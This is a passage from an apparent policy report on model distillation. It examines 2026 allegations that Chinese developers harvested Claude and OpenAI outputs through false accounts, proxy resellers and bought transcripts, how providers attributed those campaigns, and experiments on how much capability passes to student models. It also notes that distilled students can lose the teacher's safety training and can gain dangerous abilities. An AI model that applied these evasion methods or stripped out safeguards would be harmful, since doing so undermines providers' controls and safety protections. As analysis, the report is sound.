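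Distillation can give a student model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. In an invented example, a student solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, so sixteen attempts will include at least one success only 1.6% of the time, since $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$. If training on a teacher's answers raises the student's success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts rises to 56%. Javaheri and colleagues found that small models did best with distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation. Beren replies that a developer can also generate many attempts, train on the correct ones and repeat, using some extra computing power, and that the lack of an early success is rarely what holds developers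 back.

Anthropic and the three agencies reject the conclusion. Anthropic says Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and the agencies call distillation the core of those companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it improved their models. A stronger objection is that distillers also collect tasks and marks, which are close to what Beren considers the scarce ingredients of reinforcement learning.

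The views also differ on individual models. The agencies say the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that distillation from Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* (2026), credits Chinese progress to basic research and self-reliance, and points out that Chinese models come out very soon after comparable American ones. Close release dates are weak evidence either way, because fast distillation could also produce them.

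Lambert suggests that Chinese companies use American models heavily because they can't buy all the chips they want, and paying for answers from someone else's model is one of the few other ways to get more computing done. Heavy use would then show that distillation is cheap and convenient, not that American models are essential. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* (2026), Kevin Xu similarly argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies need it much less. Xu noted in June that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. In September Anthropic named Alibaba as the source of its largest campaign, so companies with plenty of data evidently may still distil.

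Lambert's explanation is not reassuring for a joint project that relies on keeping computing power from outsiders, as MAGIC and Belfield's partnership would, because answers from the project's own models would make up for part of the outsiders' shortage. The claim that capable developers need little help also applies least to smaller companies in member states, which would have access to the project's models but might not have their own expertise in reinforcement learning.

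### Wider diffusion as a benefit

Others defend distillation even if it transfers a lot:

1. Distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.
2. It helps developers with less money and computing power to learn quickly, and so spreads the benefits of AI to poorer countries.
3. Countries that depend on a few foreign developers have little influence over the technology.
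4. Rules against distillation therefore mostly protect a monopoly.

China's Ministry of Commerce makes most of this case in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It accuses the United States of using its security agencies to protect particular companies, and calls those companies' geographic restrictions unfair terms. The point about dependence comes from a separate debate about sharing the benefits of AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe technological self-determination as one of three motives for sharing, meaning that some governments want to develop their own AI and have a say in where the technology goes.

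Some Americans agree that distillation itself is legitimate. In *The distillation panic* (2026), Lambert says that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and quotes Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. He wants to stop companies from using false identities or tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning, but fears that a campaign against distillation in general would mainly hurt Western academics and small companies. Sequoia Capital complains in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that a Western company may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but not from GPT or Claude. As an investment firm, Sequoia has a financial interest in how AI companies may train their models.

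The ministry's comparison has an obvious weakness, because Chinese companies released those models for others to use, whereas the American companies forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs. A technique can be neutral and still be used without permission. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) notes that the ministry has also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice is common in both countries. The ministry could reply that it objects to the permission rules themselves, because the American companies' terms leave Chinese developers no lawful way to distill their models.

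Safety is a harder problem for this position. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities with little or none of its safety training. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either, so sharing general skills while withholding dangerous subjects may not be enough. The ministry does not discuss safeguards in its statement. It complains that a handful of companies would control a resource that ought to be open to all, and someone who fears concentrated power more than misuse could reasonably accept some loss of safety to prevent that.

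Distillation may also be a poor way to become independent. Lambert reports Xu's suggestion that companies that rely on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If so, a country whose developers trained their models mainly on a joint project's answers would still depend on the project for each new advance.

### Where the views part

The three views disagree mainly about how much capability transfers. Counts of exchanges can't settle this, because Lambert and the agencies look at similar campaigns and draw opposite conclusions. Training the same large model with and without a teacher model's answers would be much more informative, especially if both versions then went through reinforcement learning.

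People who agree on how much capability leaks could still disagree about the harm. A delay of a few months might be enough to prepare defences against a dangerous ability, or it might help very little. Much depends on whether the outside developer is a hostile military or a start-up in a member state.

Whether technical and account controls would work depends largely on resellers. If a provider can't tell ordinary customers from those whose conversations a reseller is saving to sell, looking for patterns will miss much of the leakage.

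Access tiers and law might prevent distillation when detection fails. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the public, but restricting access also limits how widely the benefits spread. Existing law offers limited help. LawAI considers patents a poor fit for distillation and doubts that answers available to any account holder can count as trade secrets. A distillation ban in a joint project's treaty would bind only the states that signed it.

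Finally, the project might share its benefits without giving access to its models. Clare and colleagues list money and the resources for developing AI as alternatives. Money would leak no capability, but it would do little for a country that wants its own AI. Resources such as computing power would help such a country much more, but they would also help it train a rival model without distillation.

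## The DeepSeek allegations and the campaigns since

Most of the public evidence about large-scale distillation concerns Chinese companies and American models, and the dispute began with DeepSeek. The company released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It also published R1's weights. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, and people soon asked whether DeepSeek had achieved this by training on answers from OpenAI's models.

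### The first suspicion and DeepSeek's reply

Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. At the time, OpenAI published no records that would have let anyone check the claim.

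DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 with the reviewers' questions. The paper gave results for the model DeepSeek had trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. That model's average score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek trained R1 itself first on a few thousand worked examples, which made its reasoning easier to read, and then by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model might have learned from those models indirectly, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers they had written. DeepSeek said it had not included such text on purpose.

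DeepSeek's denial is fairly narrow, since it denied only one deliberate use of OpenAI's outputs and conceded an accidental one. The reviewers could judge whether the method was plausible, but they had to take the contents of the training data on trust because DeepSeek did not publish it. The experiment without worked examples is better evidence than the denial, because other developers can try the same method and see whether it works.

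Critics interpret the same research differently. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model. But external data does not necessarily come from a rival's model.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. By then it was complaining mainly about DeepSeek's next models. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said distillation had continued despite its attempts to stop it.

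FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, presents the memo as an accusation of theft. OpenAI's wording was more careful in places. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Chinese developers and university laboratories using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. This description leaves open whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

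Anthropic then published counts of exchanges for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February. In April the White House accused foreign developers, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The State Department then told its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory on 8 September, and Anthropic published a longer report two days later.

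The table leaves out the June letter because the period it covers overlaps with that of the September figure for Alibaba. "Agentic" work means long tasks in which a model uses tools and acts on the results.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | What the developer reportedly sought | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Undated, disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Anthropic |
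| Moonshot | Undated, disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Undated, disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No count | Coding and agentic functions | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Training data rebuilt from its own users' sessions, marks | Anthropic |
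| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, agentic work, software engineering, low-level chip code | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, marks, tasks, data cleaning | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests | Anthropic |
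| SenseTime | Undated, disclosed September 2026 | No count | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Undated, disclosed September 2026 | No count | Customers' exchanges, through a reseller it secretly owned | Anthropic |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so all these developers had to get around that restriction. Most used many false accounts or bought access from proxy resellers, and some bought transcripts that resellers had saved. The three agencies also say that developers went through cloud providers and services that combine many models, and that teams shared premium subscriptions to save money.

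According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected exchanges from their own customers. People who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model sometimes got an answer from Claude, and Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. Some contained surveillance footage or passwords still in use. The headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to Anthropic's models.

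### What the counts can and can't tell

Anthropic's September totals come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times what it reported in February. The campaigns have probably grown, and Anthropic has probably become better at finding them. But the February figures have no dates, so nobody outside the company can calculate how fast the campaigns grew.

DeepSeek became the best-known case despite having the smallest count. In February it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, and MiniMax accounted for most of the rest. By July, DeepSeek was making about 860,000 requests a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. Its total looks small in the table because it covers only two weeks.

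The figures for Alibaba also changed quickly. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Anthropic's June letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In September Anthropic reported an average of about 1.6 million a day from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million. It described one pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts and a second pool without giving its size, so the two descriptions are hard to compare.

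An exchange isn't a standard quantity of training material either, since it can be a long coding session or a request for a single mark. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected, so its 3.4 million exchanges may have produced far fewer training examples. A count of exchanges would instead understate SenseTime's material, because the transcripts it bought came from other people's use of Claude and would not appear as SenseTime traffic.

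A joint project that set alarms by request volume would have the same difficulty, because even an accurate count of requests might not show how much training data an outside developer had obtained.

### Who attributes, and on what grounds

The companies that make these accusations also hold nearly all the evidence. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that some accounts shared payment methods and timing. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours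 of the model's release.

Someone could perhaps fake one of these signs, but faking all of them would be much harder. The match with named staff is probably the strongest evidence, because a reseller's ordinary customers would have no reason to produce it. The fit with MiniMax's plans is weaker on its own, since any heavy user might switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

Anthropic's September report gives more detail about what each developer did, but less about how Anthropic identified the developers. The missing detail matters because Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute each request separately, and an error would count exchanges under the wrong developer in the table.

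Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues that its findings support the limits on chip exports to China that it already favoured. That is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't make the findings false. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek gives them some support, because OpenAI has its own logs. Mahmood says Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

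The agencies' advisory may add less independent support than it seems to. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies and Anthropic may be relying partly on the same records. But the agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic does not, and omit Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic names. The agencies also describe distillation of GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which Anthropic could not have seen in its own logs.

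A joint project that accused a member state's company would be in much the same position as Anthropic. It would hold the logs, and the member's government would have to trust them or ask to see them. The project could let inspectors from several members examine the logs in confidence, which might make its accusation more credible than a private company's. But the logs would also contain other customers' requests, including those of other governments, so members might resist the inspections.

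### The replies

The Chinese government has responded to the allegations more often than the companies have. PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the White House's April accusation pure slander. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and said that China's AI came from technological self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the allegations had no basis in fact or law and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The foreign ministry also rejected Anthropic's September report as an attack on China that distorted the facts, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

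None of these statements addresses a particular campaign. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not dispute how the requests were routed or which models each company had targeted. At the time, the companies were not publicly known to have rebutted those details either. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and it had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the story in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

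Chen and Zhang instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common across the industry. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic named SenseTime too. Tian's argument is about whether distillation is acceptable, so its validity does not depend on whether Alibaba made any requests.

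A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt here. It might stay silent because it distilled Claude heavily, or because it sees no benefit in arguing with a foreign intelligence agency about records it can't inspect. A detailed denial would also invite questions about where its training data came from. Still, DeepSeek answered *Nature*'s reviewers on a specific point, and a similar answer about the 2026 campaigns would be useful.

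Chen and Li complain that the agencies provided no evidence, while Stan found the advisory unusually specific for a public intelligence document. Both descriptions are reasonable. The agencies' claims are precise enough for the companies to contradict, but the passage on DeepSeek contains no records readers could use to check them.

### The advisory's dates

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to public release dates, most of those models came out after DeepSeek had first released both R1 and V3.

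| Models the agencies list | Release | DeepSeek releases they could have fed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1, and everything later |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3 (March 2025, with little time), updated R1 (28 May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | 22 May and 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
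| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1 at a stretch, more plausibly V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 |

The two remaining entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI released no models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve were available before the first R1.

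If the agencies were using "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models, later versions explain much of the list. But the list still doesn't fit the stated period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, which is hard to call mid-2025, and the August releases may also be too late. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or someone merged lists from different periods.

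The advisory's list is therefore poor evidence about R1, the model that started the dispute. It omits o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary answers, but they were not trained to reason at length as o1 was. DeepSeek may still have used o1's outputs, but the advisory doesn't support the suspicion that R1 learned to reason from them.

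The list for Moonshot contains both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same image model. It also contains GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly in 2025 under a licence that lets others build on it, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without breaking any access rule.

The widely quoted $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 was for the computing time of the training run. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but outside estimates make it believable as a figure for computing time. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Fist calculated that V3 would have needed around 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for three months, compared with 20,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

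Buying the data would probably have added little to the $5.6 million total. The agencies speak of billions of tokens across all six companies. At $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price for its mid-sized models in 2025, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of that total. The agencies presumably mean that DeepSeek avoided the much larger cost of developing the capabilities itself. Whether that is true depends on how much capability the answers transferred.

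### Broken rules, training and strength

These allegations combine three claims with very different support, though people often discuss them as a single charge. The claims are that the developers broke access rules, that they trained on the outputs, and, most ambitiously, that the outputs explain why the developers' models are good.

The evidence that someone broke Anthropic's access rules is strong. Anthropic can see its own accounts, and thousands of accounts with false identities break its rules whatever their purpose. It is less certain which companies were behind them, but the February evidence is detailed enough to make DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax likely. OpenAI's memo supports a more limited conclusion about DeepSeek. An employee who reaches ChatGPT through a masked route to get help with a program also breaks the rules, but without distilling the model.

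Whether the developers trained on the outputs is harder to establish, because a provider can't log what happens to an answer after sending it. Anthropic's confidence varies by case. It says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it traced them into those models. It says Zhipu "likely" used the outputs in training. It infers the purpose of MiniMax's reseller from the service's hidden ownership and its offering of only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

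SenseTime may be the clearest case, although Anthropic gives no count for it. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could have seen part of the training process in its own logs, without having to guess how SenseTime used Claude's answers.

The other developers' training data would settle the question, but no outsider has examined it. Similar writing or reasoning in the finished models would not be enough, because a model can come to resemble another by training on text from the web, as DeepSeek said V3 might have done. Together, the patterns still make training the most likely purpose of the largest campaigns, because it is difficult to think of another reason to collect reasoning from Claude millions of times and save it in a form suited to training.

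The claim that distillation accounts for the models' strength has the least support. Apart from the size of the campaigns, the main evidence is Anthropic's experiments, in which a student model gained a lot from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. Those experiments don't show how good Alibaba's or Moonshot's models would have been without distillation. Even the White House was cautious on this point. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

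## How much capability passes through a model's answers

The best evidence of how much a student model learns comes from experiments in which researchers trained students on a known set of answers and tested them before and after. Most of these students were much smaller than the models leading companies sell, and most of the tests were in mathematics.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 several groups believed they had nearly matched ChatGPT by training small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that they were mostly mistaken. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model was which rated about 70%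 of the best model's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. This student's answers were fluent and confident, so raters without expert knowledge could easily miss its mistakes.

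Narrow imitation worked much better. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the general conversations lowered the student's score to 15, but training on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test raised it to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the original gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous dataset or a better base model, the model a developer starts from before training on the teacher's answers.

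By early 2025 developers had much better base models, and some teacher models wrote out long reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's score rose from 8 to 15 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. It reached 17 when the researchers made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped, compared with 18 for the teacher.

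An automated grader marked only about 54% of the thousand training answers as correct, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it learned particular solutions. The choice of questions also mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that the student could already solve, then drew from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. When trained on a thousand questions picked at random, the student got only 11 AIME answers right. Training on the full pool of 59,000 gave 16, one more than the selected thousand, but took more than fifty times as much computing.

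The figure of 1,000 understates how much access the method needed. The researchers collected traces for all 59,000 questions before choosing the 1,000, because they used the length of each trace as a sign of difficulty. An outside developer could do some of the filtering before querying the teacher model, but would probably still need many more than 1,000 exchanges.

DeepSeek ran a much larger version with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six students built on open Qwen and Llama models. They trained on about 800,000 examples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. This distillation was authorised, but the students trained only on text, so an outside developer with R1's full traces could have done the same. Muennighoff and colleagues list several students of the same size, which can be roughly compared.

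| 32-billion-parameter model | Teacher, with its own AIME 2024 score | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7% |
| s1, without forced extra working | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 60.0% | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 50.0% | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1, 79.8% | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1, 79.8% | 800,000 | 72.6% |

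The students differ in other ways besides the number of examples, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little. Still, comparing the two students with 17,000 examples suggests that a better teacher helps a lot. With R1 as the teacher, 47 times as many examples added only about 9 points.

Several things changed between 2023 and 2025, and no experiment separates their effects. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen a lot of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it first trained on, so the thousand traces mostly activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation. This fits the older result quite well, since Gudibande and colleagues also argued that a model gets most of its capability from its first training and that later training on answers helps draw it out.

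The exchanges also differed in content. A chat answer mostly gives a conclusion, while a reasoning trace also shows the teacher's steps, checks and corrected mistakes. The 2025 successes were mainly in mathematics and similar subjects, so they resemble the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023.

A very small model can apparently learn to work through competition problems without acquiring a large model's knowledge. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME math competition, far above the 9.3% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%.

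### How size, data and teacher combine

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on ordinary text. This is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, so a lower loss is better. The formula they fitted is

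$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by training on the same number of tokens of real text. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

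The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, with diminishing returns to both. If it reached zero, the student's loss would equal the teacher's. The teacher's own size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The factors in front of the bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second. Past some point the second effect outweighs the first and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. When the teacher is a much stronger learner than the student, the middle bracket is close to 1 and the formula is roughly $L_S = L_T + K/L_T^{c_0}$, where $K$ stands for the last bracket. With invented values of $c_0 = 2$ and $K = 4$, teachers with losses of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6 produce students with losses of 3.14, 3.00 and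 3.16, so the middle teacher is best. If a bigger student or more data halves $K$ to 2, the students' losses fall to 2.82, 2.50 and 2.38, and the strongest teacher is best.

This may be one reason for Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. It also suggests that developers who can train large students can gain more from a frontier model's answers than small developers can, at least for this kind of training.

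Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on real text. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well. Below a threshold of data or computing power that rises with the student's size, distillation was more efficient if a teacher already existed. If a developer had to train a teacher to produce only one student, ordinary training was better. An outside developer that queries another organisation's model does not have to pay to train a teacher, so distillation can be the more efficient option.

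The numbers themselves don't apply to distillation through an API. The students in these experiments were trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token, over as many as 512 billion tokens. At Anthropic's 2025 price of $15 per million tokens, a developer would pay about $7.7 million to generate that much text and still wouldn't get the probabilities. The formula also predicts loss on ordinary text, which is only loosely related to performance on hard problems.

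### What distillation adds to reinforcement learning

A capable outside developer would use reinforcement learning with or without a teacher, so the relevant benefit of distillation is how much better its model becomes if it distils first. Javaheri and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale. They trained base models by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one after the other, using the same questions each time. The smallest student had a smaller teacher than the others, which learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests for the five models trained in all three ways.

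| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Gain from adding distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
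| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for all five models, and for two of three larger models that were not trained with the two methods combined. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write code and then make up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because it often led to correct answers, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code.

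The last column is the closest public estimate of how much a teacher helps a developer that can do its own reinforcement learning. It helped the Qwen models very little, which supports Beren's view that strong developers do most of the work themselves. Llama and Gemma gained much more. Some Qwen models are known to respond unusually well to reinforcement learning, so the Qwen results may be a poor guide to other models.

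DeepSeek found the opposite, that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for the student that learned from R1. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives averages across DeepSeek's four tests of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning. It also cites a much closer result from the French company Mistral, 60.71 for distillation and 58.91 for reinforcement learning.

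The difference between the teachers probably explains much of this. R1 was far better than anything a 32-billion-parameter model could reach through its own attempts, whereas Javaheri and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The quality of the reinforcement learning also matters. In their comparison at 32 billion parameters, two models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6% and 85.1%, while a student of R1 averaged 91.4%. But when the best models score above 90%, a test is a poor guide to which would do better on harder problems.

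The tests may also have put some distilled students at a disadvantage. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the traces of a newer model, Qwen3-14B, its average score fell from 70.0% to 54.4%. An extreme capacity gap could explain the drop, but so could the token limit. Qwen3 tends to write long traces, and a student that copied this habit might have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. The student's scores fell much more on the two harder tests than on the easy one, as one would expect if the limit cut answers short.

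Distillation and reinforcement learning also improve a model in different ways, which accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a student trained with reinforcement learning solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other, while a distilled student solves them 60% and 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first student averages 45% and the distilled student 35%. With 32 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the first student averages about 50% because it never solves the second problem, while the distilled student averages about 98%.

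Javaheri and colleagues saw this pattern when they sampled 256 answers to each question. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation did more to raise the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts. This gives reinforcement learning a better starting point after distillation, and it suggests that distillation can do more than activate what a model could already do fairly often.

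The two training methods penalise different mistakes. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, distillation pushes down

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_a p_T(a)\log\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}$$

The sum weights each answer by the teacher's probability of giving it. The penalty is large if the student gives a near-zero probability to an answer the teacher favours, so the student spreads its probability over everything the teacher does, and some of that probability ends up on wrong answers. Javaheri and colleagues prove that a common form of reinforcement learning instead reduces $D(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, where $p_T$ is now the distribution of an imaginary teacher that strongly favours correct answers. Because the weights are now the student's own probabilities, the student can do well by repeating one reliable method and ignoring the others. It then becomes more accurate without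 solving many new kinds of problem. Javaheri and colleagues call this a speculative explanation of their pass@k results.

All of these tests were in mathematics, and no model trained by the combined route had more than 3 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test of whether the same pattern holds for frontier models. If it does, a strong outside developer would gain a few points on such tests by training on a joint project's answers, and a company that couldn't afford much reinforcement learning would gain far more.

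### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic can run experiments much closer to the real campaigns, because it has a frontier teacher and records of what the distillers asked. In September 2026, it reported experiments in which training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected produced significant gains in agentic work, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning.

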